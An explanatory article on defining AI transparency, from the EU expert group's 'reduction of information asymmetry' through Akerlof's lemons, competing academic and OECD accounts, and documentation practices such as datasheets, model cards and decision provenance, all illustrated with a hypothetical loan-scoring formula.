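# Transparency as reduced information asymmetry: describing, testing, reproducing and explaining AI decisions

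## What does it mean to call transparency a reduction of information asymmetry?

Demands for transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) concern what people can find out about an AI system: how its developers built it, what data they used, and how it reaches a decision about somebody. Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use such systems to help make decisions, and the person concerned often sees only the result. In December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, used a term from economics to define transparency. According to its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), transparency "concerns the reduction of information asymmetry". An information asymmetry exists when one party to a dealing knows something relevant that another party does not. For example, a bank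 may know why it refused a loan when the customer doesn't. It is less clear what the definition requires when the bank doesn't know either.

### From past cases to a decision

In older decision software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning the programmer supplies past cases and a training program works out a rule from them. *A Definition of AI* (2018), a companion paper that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published the same day, explains the most common variety, supervised learning. Developers give the system example inputs with the correct outputs and hope that the resulting rule also works on cases outside the examples.

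A hypothetical lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers that list their income, existing debt and years of credit history, each labeled "repaid" or "did not repay". The training program starts with arbitrary weights for the three facts, computes a number for each borrower in the training data, measures how much those numbers disagree with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the disagreement. It repeats this until further adjustment hardly helps. The final weights are the model's parameters. The developers then test the model on borrowers they kept out of the training data to see how often it errs. According to the companion paper, some error always remains.

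Suppose training ends with this formula, with income and debt in thousands:

z = 0.08 × income − 0.22 × debt + 0.35 × years of credit history − 0.7

The number z is the applicant's score. The lender approves the loan if z is at least 0, and this cut-off is called the threshold. People at the lender choose the threshold, not the training process, based on how many bad loans they will accept to get more business.

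An applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two years of credit history. Her score is 2.4 − 2.64 + 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.24, and the lender refuses her. She could calculate this on her phone if she had the formula.

### Used cars

The economics behind the 2018 definition starts with *The Market for "Lemons"*, in which Akerlof (1970) asked why a new car loses so much of its price on leaving the showroom. He answered that an owner learns, over months of driving, whether the car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. A buyer cannot tell, so good and bad used cars must sell at the same price.

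This example follows the two-quality version of the argument in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year. In it, half the used cars are good and half are lemons. Owners would sell a good car for 8,000 and a lemon for 4,000, and buyers who could tell them apart would pay 10,000 and 5,000. If buyers could see quality, every car would be sold and both sides would gain. Since they can't, they will pay at most 7,500, the average value to them, and the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers work this out, so only lemons are sold, at somewhere between 4,000 and 5,000. For each good car that goes unsold, buyer and seller together miss out on a gain of 2,000.

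The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where the market disappears entirely. He assumed that car quality, measured by what a car is worth to its owner, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that buyers value any car at one and a half times that amount. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and three quarters of p to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever p is.

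If the owners in the two-quality market couldn't tell good cars from lemons either, an owner would value a car at the average of 6,000 and a buyer at 7,500, so every car would sell. Akerlof briefly made the same point about his model, noting that trade continues when both sides hold the same uncertain estimates. The market therefore fails because owners know more than buyers, not simply because buyers are uncertain about quality.

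Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, later distinguished hidden information, where one party has observed something that the other has not, from hidden action, where one party does something that the other cannot watch. The car seller has hidden information. Arrow's standard example of hidden action is a doctor's diligence, which a patient can neither check nor infer from the result, because careful treatment sometimes fails and careless treatment sometimes works.

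A refused applicant faces both hidden information and hidden action. The hidden information is the weights and the threshold behind the refusal. The hidden action is whether the lender's staff checked the old records for mistakes, and whether they spent ten seconds or ten minutes on her file. Publishing the formula would reveal the weights, but she can't learn how carefully the staff worked unless someone keeps records of the work as it happens.

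In lending, the asymmetry first runs the other way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences opens its list of examples with the borrower, who knows more than the lender about whether the loan will be repaid. Akerlof used this to explain why village moneylenders in India could charge 15, 25 or even 50 per cent while the big city banks' prime rates ran from 6 to 10. The moneylender knew his clients personally, and an outsider who tried to undercut him would have attracted the borrowers least likely to repay. A scoring model replaces that personal knowledge. It narrows the lender's disadvantage but creates a new one for the borrower, who cannot see the rule used to judge her. Fully disclosing the rule might partly restore the lender's disadvantage, since applicants could arrange their figures to pass. The expert group acknowledged this kind of tension in its draft, noting that transparency "can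 open the door to misuse".

### What the 2018 draft asks for

The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members, from companies such as Google, Bosch and Zalando and from universities, consumer bodies and trade unions. Its draft was not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the web page for the draft, records over 500 comments from a consultation that closed on 1 February 2019. The final guidelines of 2019 define transparency in different terms.

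In the draft, transparency is the last of ten requirements, and its definition has three sentences. The first describes transparency as a reduction of information asymmetry. The second introduces explainability "as a form of transparency" and equates it with the capability "to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which AI systems make decisions and learn to adapt. The capability also covers the provenance and dynamics of the data, meaning where the data came from and how they change as people use the system. The third requires openness about choices concerning data sources, development processes and stakeholders. This applies to every model that uses human data, affects human beings or has some other morally significant impact, and the invented lender would meet at least two of these conditions.

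For the lender, describing means writing down what the records contain, how training went and what the formula is for. Inspecting means somebody can examine the system and try it out, and "testable" has that sense from here on. Reproducing is vaguer. It could mean getting −0.24 again for the same applicant, getting the same formula from the same records, or confirming the accuracy the lender reports. The experts did not say which they meant, although under a separate requirement, robustness, they asked that independent evaluators be able to confirm and reproduce the accuracy of results.

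A year before the draft, Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, defined transparency as the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms of decision. She then sat on the expert group, and the draft uses nearly the same words to define explainability. But Dignum kept transparency separate from accountability, which included the duty to explain and justify a decision to the people it affects. Because the draft borrows only her formula for transparency, its definition of explainability does not mention giving anybody a reason. The experts did want reasons, since elsewhere in the draft they wrote that laypersons should be able to understand the causality of a decision process that significantly affects people's lives.

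### Who lacks what

An information asymmetry needs two parties, but the definition doesn't specify either. According to the article *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, the key question is who a system should be more transparent to. At least four parties matter, and each lacks different information.

The provider, who builds the system or puts it on the market, has the training data and test results but may know little about how customers use the system or on whom. The deployer, who uses the system to make or support decisions, knows its own clients, but if it bought the system, it may have little more than a score and the provider's description. A regulator or auditor knows what to look for but depends on others for access. The affected person, about whom the decision is made, knows her own circumstances and any mistakes in her file better than anyone, but she knows the least about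 the system and may not know it exists.

The High-Level Expert Group recognised some of this in its draft, which lets individuals and groups request evidence of the parameters and instructions behind a decision from developers, organisations that use the system, or others in the supply chain. The group also wants systems to be intelligible to people with different levels of expertise. Information that helps one party can still be useless to another. For example, a table of weights may be exactly what an auditor needs, but most applicants would learn nothing from it.

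Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that arise to counter uncertainty about quality, and none of them makes the buyer an expert. A patient can rely on a doctor's licence without learning any medicine. Similarly, a well-informed auditor might protect an applicant who knows very little, provided the applicant has grounds to trust the auditor.

The invented lender built its model itself, so it is provider and deployer at once. After the refusal, the gaps look like this:

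- The applicant does not know the weights or the threshold, which facts about her counted, or whether the lender had her debt down correctly as 12.
- An auditor who has the formula still does not know where the old records came from, who is missing from them, how staff labelled people who repaid late, what other models the developers tried and dropped, or whether the formula on paper is the one that runs on the lender's computers.
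- The lender does not know whether this applicant would have repaid. Having refused her, it will never find out. It also does not know why a longer credit history goes with repayment in its data, only that it does.

### What nobody knows

If the lender kept decent records, it could fill nearly every gap on the applicant's and the auditor's lists by handing something over. But its own list includes whether the applicant would have repaid, which no document records. Disclosure moves knowledge from someone who has it to someone who lacks it, so it can't help when nobody has it. We call it shared ignorance when nobody, including the developer, knows a fact about a system.

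The problem hardly comes up with hand-written rules. In *AI and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley quotes the philosopher Scott Robbins as saying that such a system is opaque only if the institution running it does not want people to know how it decides. Opacity of this kind is purely an information asymmetry. The lender's formula is close to this case even though a training program produced it, because anyone who has the formula can see that debt lowered the applicant's score by 2.64.

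If the lender replaced the formula with a neural network, a web of small processing units joined by weighted connections, the model might have a million parameters instead of four. The lender could publish them all and log every step from her application to the refusal, yet still might be unable to say why she was below the line, because no single parameter stands for anything as recognisable as debt. The expert group acknowledged in 2018 that training leaves a network with numerical values that are "difficult to correlate with the results", and that a trace of a decision can show how it came about without always showing why. The companion paper uses "black-box AI" for systems where it is impossible to trace back the reason for certain decisions, whether or not anything is kept secret.

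Developers do not fully understand their AI systems, at least the largest ones, even though they have full access to them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported in September 2026 that leading figures in AI admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. To an applicant, though, a developer who can't explain a decision sounds much like one who won't, so one might suspect developers of claiming ignorance to protect their secrets.

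Several widely used methods for looking inside networks can produce plausible-looking explanations even for a network with random parameters that has had no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to human emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. A developer can therefore have every parameter and a convincing explanation, and still not know the reason for a decision. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is, but they don't conclude that the methods are worthless. Research of that kind can reduce shared ignorance over time, but it depends on new discoveries,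 which a duty to publish does not bring about.

Some shared ignorance is much easier to fix. If the lender has never compared its error rates for younger and older applicants, nobody knows what they are, but an analyst with the records could work them out in an afternoon. Reading the program would probably not reveal such a pattern because, as *Transparency in artificial intelligence* points out, harmful effects of this sort emerge from the combination of data and learning. The lender has no results to disclose until someone makes the comparison, so a duty to test would achieve a lot that a duty to disclose existing knowledge could not.

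The analogy with used cars also fails here. In Akerlof's market, ignorance shared equally by buyers and sellers did no harm because the price adjusted for it, but a refused applicant has no price to adjust. She wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what she could do about it, and the lender's equal ignorance doesn't help her. If "reduction of information asymmetry" were taken literally, a lender could achieve it by destroying its records and forgetting its own formula, because it would then know as little as its applicants. The demand that someone be able to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanism rules this out, so the draft's second sentence matters more than its first.

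## How else has transparency been defined, and where do the accounts conflict?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) dropped the wording about information asymmetry within four months. Its final guidelines, published in April 2019, divide transparency into three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. Other bodies and scholars define transparency in ways that fit neither version. Some mean that an expert can follow the model, and others mean that a bank sends customers a letter explaining why it turned them down, so a lender can be fully transparent by one definition and not at all by another.

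### The expert group changes its mind

Traceability means documenting the datasets, how staff gathered and labelled them, the algorithms, and the system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as where an organisation chooses to use the system. People whose lives a system significantly affects should be able to get a prompt explanation, suited to the expertise of whoever asks. Communication means that people know they are dealing with an AI system and something about its accuracy and limits. The research project PANELFIT restates the requirement in nearly the same words in its guidelines.

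This repairs the main omission in the draft's definition, which did not entitle anyone to a reason for a decision. But the experts also removed part of what the draft had said about reproduction. The draft had called for reproducing the mechanism under transparency and the accuracy of results under robustness, where the AI HLEG warned that complexity, randomness and sensitivity to training conditions can make reproduction difficult.

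The final guidelines kept only the demand for reproducibility under robustness. Under technical robustness and safety, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which welcomed and summarised the final guidelines, states that outcomes "should be reproducible". Its paragraph on transparency does not mention reproduction. The draft had already leaned this way in its closing checklist for developers, which put all the questions on reproducibility under robustness. The questions on transparency dealt with the system's purpose and with traceability.

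The move matters because it changes the purpose of reproduction. As part of transparency, reproduction lets an outsider confirm that the lender's description of its model is true, but as part of robustness it is a quality of the product, like resistance to hacking, which the lender could test internally. Traceability only partly replaces the outside check, because the lender has to keep records of its data and decisions but the definition does not specify who may read them.

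### What the consultation objected to

The Center for Data Innovation, a research institute, asked the experts to drop transparency and explainability from the draft in its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that these requirements would hold algorithms to a standard nobody applies to human decisions, since people are already refused jobs, college places and loans without learning why. It also argued that the requirements would rule out some accurate algorithms that are hard to explain, and could force companies to reveal source code, which competitors would copy.

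The Center for Data Innovation proposed replacing both requirements with "algorithmic accountability", meaning that the operator has controls to verify that a system works as intended and to find and correct harmful results. For the invented lender, this would probably mean regular checks on its error rates. The applicant would benefit if the checks were good, but she would have to trust the lender that they were.

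Others criticised the draft from the opposite side. The EKD Brussels Office (2019), which speaks for Germany's Protestant church, found it business-friendly and too vague about risks. A watchdog group and members of a Swiss research programme rejected the whole approach in AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The European Commission nevertheless reported that respondents overall welcomed the guidelines' practical nature.

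Three responses out of more than 500 aren't enough to show why the experts rewrote their definition. In the final text, the experts concede that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, which is one of the Center's points, but they kept both requirements.

### Enough to challenge the result

*Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, defines transparency by what people need in order to deal with an AI system. It means disclosing that AI is in use, with effort proportionate to the importance of the interaction. It also means enabling people to understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates in its setting, so that consumers, for example, can choose better.

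The OECD says transparency "does not in general extend" to disclosing source code or sharing proprietary datasets, because such material may be too complex to help explain an outcome and may also be a trade secret.

The OECD treats explainability as a separate demand: people affected by an outcome should be able to understand how it came about, well enough to challenge it. A company can meet this demand by naming the main or decisive factors, by setting out the data or logic behind the result, or by explaining why two similar-looking cases ended differently. The OECD also acknowledges that making a model explainable may require developers to reduce its variables to a number people can keep track of, which can reduce accuracy, and that the expense may fall hardest on small firms.

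The argument from complexity is weak for the lender's formula, which has four numbers. It is much stronger for a network with a million parameters, at least if the applicant is the only person who would read them.

### When the model is hard to understand

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning identified three sources of opacity, or obstacles to understanding an algorithm, according to *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023), which builds on her work. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret on purpose. The people looking at it may lack the technical skill to read it. Even skilled readers have difficulty because machine learning works by mathematical optimisation over a great many variables, which doesn't match the way people reason about meaning.

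Each source needs its own remedy. Publication ends secrecy, and training or a competent helper makes up for the lack of skill, but neither removes the mismatch. The lender's applicant currently faces only secrecy and perhaps the lack of skill. If the lender switched to a neural network, she would also face the mismatch, as would the lender's own engineers.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* addresses this last problem and distinguishes models that are transparent in themselves from explanations produced afterwards for models that aren't. The lender's formula is transparent in itself because anyone who has it can see what each fact contributed. For a neural network, developers might instead produce a heat map of the parts of the input that mattered most, or find similar past cases. Larsson and colleagues describe the same division and report the computer scientist Cynthia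 Rudin's view that developers should always try to use inherently transparent models when the stakes are high.

Lipton therefore treats transparency as a feature of the model, whether or not outsiders have seen the model. Under this definition, the lender could keep its formula secret and the model would be just as transparent.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into finer categories. She writes mainly about scientists who cannot follow their own software. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, algorithms discard all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. When colleagues considered giving more of that work to neural networks, some physicists called the idea "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the network had discarded an event.

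Creel distinguishes three things a scientist might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the input data.

The lender's model shows why it helps to keep these apart. Take an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2.9 years of credit history. By the formula her score is 0.075, so she passes. Suppose, however, that the programmer wrote code that counts only complete years. The program treats 2.9 as 2, computes −0.24 and refuses her. Someone who had read the formula but not the code would expect an approval. A mistake in the run would be even harder to find. Suppose the applicant from the first example owed 9, but a clerk typed 12. Her correct score was 0.42, and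 she should have had the loan. The formula and the code would both be correct, and only a record of her case would reveal the error.

Creel uses the division to argue against philosophers who had said that scientists should stop insisting on transparency where they can't achieve it. In large climate models, for instance, programmers add patches that make the parts work together but have no basis in theory, until it is hard to say which algorithm the whole program follows. Creel replies that people can often get one form of transparency when they can't get the others, and should seek the form their task requires. She explicitly leaves aside secrecy and readers who lack the necessary skills. The lender's engineers can therefore use her account to decide what to look for, but not to determine what they owe an applicant.

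### Seeing or being told

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, think that explanation has pushed out disclosure, which they consider more important. They distinguish a logic of disclosure from a logic of communication. Under disclosure, outsiders get the original documents, minutes and datasets or, for AI, the model, its code and its training data. Under communication, the organisation keeps the material and decides what to tell outsiders, who cannot check its account against the original.

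Busuioc and colleagues give the European Central Bank as an example from before the AI debates. Under pressure to be more open, the bank argued in its annual reports that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and it resisted giving access to the raw information. They see the same move in explainable AI, where developers often build a second, simpler model to explain a complicated one. The owner can keep the complicated model secret, and supplies the explanation despite having an interest in how it turns out.

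The problem can arise without anyone lying. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant only that her debt was too high. This is true, since she would have passed with a debt of 10.9. But she would also have passed with one more year of credit history, or with an income of 33 instead of 30. The lender chooses which of these reasons to give, so it can cite her debt to avoid discussing how it treats people with short credit histories.

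Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens would learn little from a model's code, but argue that journalists, regulators and researchers can read it on their behalf and raise the alarm. These groups already investigate secret models, but have to reconstruct them by guesswork from the outside. Busuioc and colleagues also accept that disclosure alone holds nobody to account, because somebody still has to question the organisation and impose consequences. Ananny and Crawford go further in *Seeing without knowing*, which presents ten limitations of the transparency ideal.

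Some worry that people will exploit a published model. Busuioc and colleagues follow Rudin, who argues that attempts to game a well-designed system serve its purpose. For example, an applicant who learns that debt counts against her and pays some of it off becomes a safer borrower. The argument seems right in her case, but it doesn't cover an applicant who moves her debt into her brother's name for a month. A lender that relies on three facts would have trouble telling the two applicants apart.

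They cite the expert group's final guidelines as evidence of the shift to explanation. This is only partly fair, since traceability demands the kind of detailed record that disclosure needs. But the guidelines don't say that outsiders may see the record, so a lender could comply with the wording and still control everything the public hears.

### Who is reading, and who may look

In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz objected that computer scientists' work on explainability is too narrow. They listed six further matters that decide how much people can find out:

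- property rights in code and data
- the need to prevent abuse
- users' own understanding of data and algorithms
- the words and symbols in which a company describes its system
- the markets through which personal data travel before they reach a model
- the way personalised results hide patterns, because each person sees only her own

The last of these is easy to overlook. Even if the lender gave every rejected applicant an accurate reason, a regulator might still not know that the lender rejects young people twice as often as old people.

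Larsson and Heintz concluded that transparency is best understood as a balancing of interests. Larsson and colleagues later reduced the scheme to four facets: explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-offs. By mediation they mean the form in which information reaches people, and they cite an experiment in which even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice that a model was not working properly. To improve literacy, they recommend better education about AI, which helps people, but they warn that a policy that relies on it can leave each customer responsible for scrutinising the companies she deals with.

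Larsson and colleagues describe transparency as a process under negotiation. This fairly describes how companies, courts and agencies behave, but it doesn't specify when a lender has done enough, so it is hard to tell whether the lender has been transparent.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave a more definite answer to the question of balance in 2015, when he proposed qualified transparency for markets that run on data. Under his proposal, an authority or auditor examines the whole system and keeps what it learns confidential. Paul de Laat, writing in 2018 about people who game machine-learning systems, similarly concluded that full transparency is feasible only for oversight bodies. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and the personal data in the training records, and it keeps applicants from learning details they could use to game the system.

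Confidential access depends entirely on the examiners. Larsson and colleagues note that the EU's draft AI Act took this approach, giving authorities access to source code, but provided for only 1 to 25 extra full-time staff in each member state. Critics of the draft called that "dangerously optimistic". Busuioc and colleagues object more fundamentally that confidential access divides people into insiders and outsiders and removes whole areas from public view.

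### Three ways to run the same lender

In the first case, the lender publishes only its formula and threshold. In the second, it publishes only where its data came from and how well the model did in tests. In the third, it gives each refused applicant one true reason and publishes nothing. The table applies each account to these cases. Some verdicts are inferences, since Burrell, Lipton and Creel describe obstacles to understanding and do not set duties for lenders.

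| Account | Who must know what | Formula published | Data sources and test results published | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG, 2018 draft | Someone can describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanism and the data's origin | Partly: origin of data missing | Partly: mechanism missing | No |
| AI HLEG, 2019 | Records allow tracing; affected people get explanations and know they face AI | Partly | Partly | Partly |
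| OECD | Affected people know AI is in use and can challenge the result | More than required, but may need explaining | Partly: no help with a challenge | Yes, if she knows AI was involved and the reason lets her object |
| Burrell | Readers face no secrecy, lack of skill or mismatch | Yes, for anyone who can do the sum | No | No |
| Lipton | People who have the model can follow it | Yes | Yes: same model | Yes: same model |
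| Creel | Skilled users know the algorithm, the code or the run | Functional only | No | No |
| Busuioc and colleagues | Outsiders see the original material | Largely | Weakly: the lender chose and summarised it | No |
| Larsson and colleagues | Each audience gets what it can use, subject to other interests | Depends on the readers | Depends on the readers | Helps the applicant, not a supervisor |
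| Qualified transparency | Trusted experts see everything relevant | Only if experts also see the data | Only if experts see the rest | Only if experts see the rest |

The accounts disagree most about giving the applicant only a reason for the decision. By the OECD's standard, that may be nearly all the applicant needs, but Busuioc and colleagues do not consider it transparency at all.

The verdicts also change if the lender replaces its formula with a neural network and publishes the network's million parameters. Under Lipton's definition, the model is no longer transparent in any of the three cases, and any reason the lender gives becomes an after-the-fact explanation. The mismatch Burrell describes also appears. For Busuioc and colleagues, though, publishing the parameters still counts as disclosure, because a researcher can run the network and see how it treats different applicants.

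### Which disagreements are only about words

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, doubts that people who worry about opacity always have the same problems in mind. Some treat transparency as a property of an AI system, and others as a matter of what people can know. To test whether two accounts really disagree, one can restate both without the word "transparency" and check whether they still conflict.

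Lipton and Busuioc and colleagues hardly conflict. Lipton would say that people can follow the lender's formula, and Busuioc and colleagues would say that nobody outside has seen it. Both are true if the lender keeps an understandable formula secret. There is also little conflict over "algorithmic transparency", which Lipton, as Creel points out, applies to the procedure that trains a model, while Creel's own term covers the trained model too. Engineers may understand how training adjusts a network's weights without knowing what the finished network does with a loan application, so it helps to ask which of the two somebody means. The OECD treats explainability as separate from transparency but related to it, while the AI HLEG treats it as part of transparency, but the difference matters little because both want the applicant to have an explanation.

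The European Commission uses the term in another sense. In *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026), the AI Act's "transparency obligations" are duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at certain AI-made content. A lender could put such a notice on its website without revealing anything about how it makes decisions.

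Other disputes would remain even if everyone used the same terms, such as whether a refused applicant is owed a reason at all, on which the Center for Data Innovation and the expert group disagree. The Center's comparison with human decisions is accurate as a description, but it could just as well support asking more of human lenders.

The OECD and Busuioc and colleagues disagree about whether outsiders are owed the original material. The OECD argues that code is too complex to be useful, which is true for most applicants but not for a journalist or statistician acting on their behalf. In those cases, the only remaining argument against releasing it is that it contains trade secrets. That argument depends on whose interests should give way, which no definition of transparency can settle.

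Supporters of qualified transparency would give the material to experts but not to the public. Whether that is enough for the applicant depends partly on facts such as how many people would game a published formula, whether the authority has staff who can understand a model, and what records the lender kept for inspectors to examine.

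## What must be written down about data and development, and how much of it is?

An inspector who visits the lender can examine only what its staff wrote down or kept. Machine learning had no standard form for such records until 2018, when researchers proposed separate forms for datasets, trained models, whole AI services and the chain of steps behind a decision. Companies have adopted some of these forms, usually with changes, but the largest AI developers still publish little about their training data.

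### A datasheet for the lender's records

In electronics, even the simplest component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar datasheet for the data that developers use to train and test models. It is a list of questions in seven groups, covering the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance.

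Some of the questions in a datasheet are easy, such as how many records there are and who paid for them. Others could embarrass the creators, such as whether the people in the data knew it was being collected, consented and can withdraw consent. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, when the questions can still change what they do. They also don't want software to fill in the datasheet, because its main purpose for creators is to make them think.

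For the lender, the most important question is whether the dataset contains every possible case or only a sample, and if the sample is unrepresentative, why. Suppose 10,000 people applied for loans and staff approved 6,000. The lender knows which of the 6,000 repaid, but not whether the other 4,000 would have, so those 4,000 can't be in the training data.

This can distort the formula. Take 1,000 past applicants with short credit histories, of whom 200 had held the same job for ten years. Staff approved those 200 and refused the other 800, but nobody recorded the jobs. If 180 of the 200 repaid, the training program calculates a repayment rate of 90 per cent for people with short histories and gives a short history almost no penalty. If only 60 per cent of the other 800 would have repaid, the rate for all 1,000 would have been 66 per cent. The lender now applies the formula to everyone, including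 the kind of people its staff used to refuse, and approves too many of them. The error can also go the other way. If staff had instead approved their own friends, and the friends had repaid badly, a short history would look worse than it is, and the applicant with two years of history would be scored too low.

Nobody could find this flaw by reading the formula, because its four numbers look equally reasonable with or without it. The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal it either, because the borrowers set aside for testing had all been approved too. But one sentence in a datasheet would alert an auditor, by stating that the lender knows about repayment only for applicants its staff approved.

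The datasheet can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because the lender doesn't know either. To learn more, the lender could approve a small random selection of applicants who score below the threshold and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and it would have no reason to try this unless somebody had noticed that the data was missing.

A datasheet also depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever fills it in. Gebru and colleagues state that it is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. Often the person filling it in did not make the dataset. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the form for machine translation and for experts who document other people's data. It leaves out several of the original questions because such an expert rarely knows much about how the data were collected or processed. The lender would have the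 same trouble if it had bought its old records from a bank that has since closed.

The original datasheet's questions also have gaps. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), they cover sensitive data and access by outsiders, but they address maintenance only in general terms and don't cover keeping the dataset secure.

### Model cards and averages that hide people

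Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document for the trained model. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections:

- details of the model, such as its version and developer
- intended use
- factors that may affect performance, such as the groups of people involved
- metrics, including any decision threshold
- evaluation data
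- training data
- results, broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The section on intended use also covers uses the developer advises against. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes these as uses that people could easily confuse with the intended ones. On its card, the lender might warn that a formula trained on small personal loans is unsuitable for mortgages or for screening tenants.

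Mitchell and colleagues put the most emphasis on breaking down results by group and by combinations of groups. They illustrate why with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges replied that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the women were white and the Black workers were men, so Black women had no chance of either job.

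The lender could make the same mistake with its error rates. Suppose its test data include 400 people who repaid, with 100 in each of four groups, and the formula would have refused some of them:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 15% |
| 30 and over | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 15% |
| All ages | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A card that gave results only by age and only by sex would show 15 per cent for each age group and each sex, even though the formula would wrongly refuse young women five times as often as young men. To find this out, the lender needs to know its borrowers' age and sex, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear whether a dataset should label people with such characteristics.

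The card requires much less detail about training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to provide details, and in that case they ask only for a minimum, such as how the training data divide among the relevant groups. They also don't expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. The lender could therefore report the ages of its 6,000 past borrowers and complete every section of the card without mentioning the 4,000 people it refused. This is one reason to keep a datasheet as well, and Mitchell and colleagues present the two documents as complements.

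### Everything around the model

Much can go wrong outside the model. The lender's website might round income down to the nearest thousand, a fraud filter might block some applications before the model scores them, and staff might have permission to overrule the model. A model card could omit all of this because none of it is part of the trained model.

In 2018, IBM's researchers introduced FactSheets. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may contain several models, and the supplier fills it in, much as a manufacturer declares that a product meets a standard. Meta later argued that the risk arises from the combination of data, model and product, and therefore called for "system-level transparency". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the system card to that argument and compares a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go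 anywhere.

System cards differ a lot between companies. Sidhpurwala and colleagues counted 22 that Meta had published to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic write theirs for more technical readers and concentrate on what a new model can do and how it performed in safety tests, including attempts by outsiders to make it misbehave. Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes", while Google prefers model cards with separate safety documents.

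Customers can't easily compare two products without a common structure. In 2026 Free Systems' website *Model Cards* began turning the cards of leading models into trading cards, so that readers could compare them and look for gaps in the reporting. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want a stricter remedy, with a fixed minimum set of fields in a format that software can read.

### The history of one decision

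The lender could complete all of these documents without mentioning the refused applicant, because they describe the system in general. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed a record that follows the data through to particular decisions. It covers a decision's inputs, where they came from, what the system did with them and what happened as a result. They call this chain a decision pipeline, and it includes people's design choices as well as events while the system was running.

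The applicant owed 9, but the clerk typed 12. A record of her case might show that a credit bureau sent the figure 9 on Monday, the clerk entered 12 on Tuesday, and the current version of the formula then returned −0.24. It might also show that the lender reported the refusal to the bureau, and that a phone company saw the report and asked her for a deposit. With that record, the lender could correct her score and tell the bureau and the phone company to correct their records. A datasheet can't provide such a record, and Gebru and colleagues say they did not design datasheets to track provenance or versions.

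But the record usually covers only what happens inside the organisation. Singh and colleagues point out that people generally lose sight of data once the data pass to another company, or even to another piece of software. If the bureau had received a wrong figure from a shop, the lender's record would show only that the bureau sent 12. The lender could trace the mistake further only if the bureau and the shop had also kept records that others could connect.

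Sidhpurwala and colleagues reported in 2025 that work on standards for data provenance was still unfinished. They recommend storing a cryptographic hash at each step. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes can therefore reveal later tampering, but they can't show whether the original record was correct.

### Scoring the largest developers

So far the lender has built its own model, and the hypothetical inspector can ask its staff about the data. Suppose the lender now buys a language model to read applicants' bank statements and estimate their income. It becomes the deployer of a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The lender can document that part of its system only as well as the developer allows.

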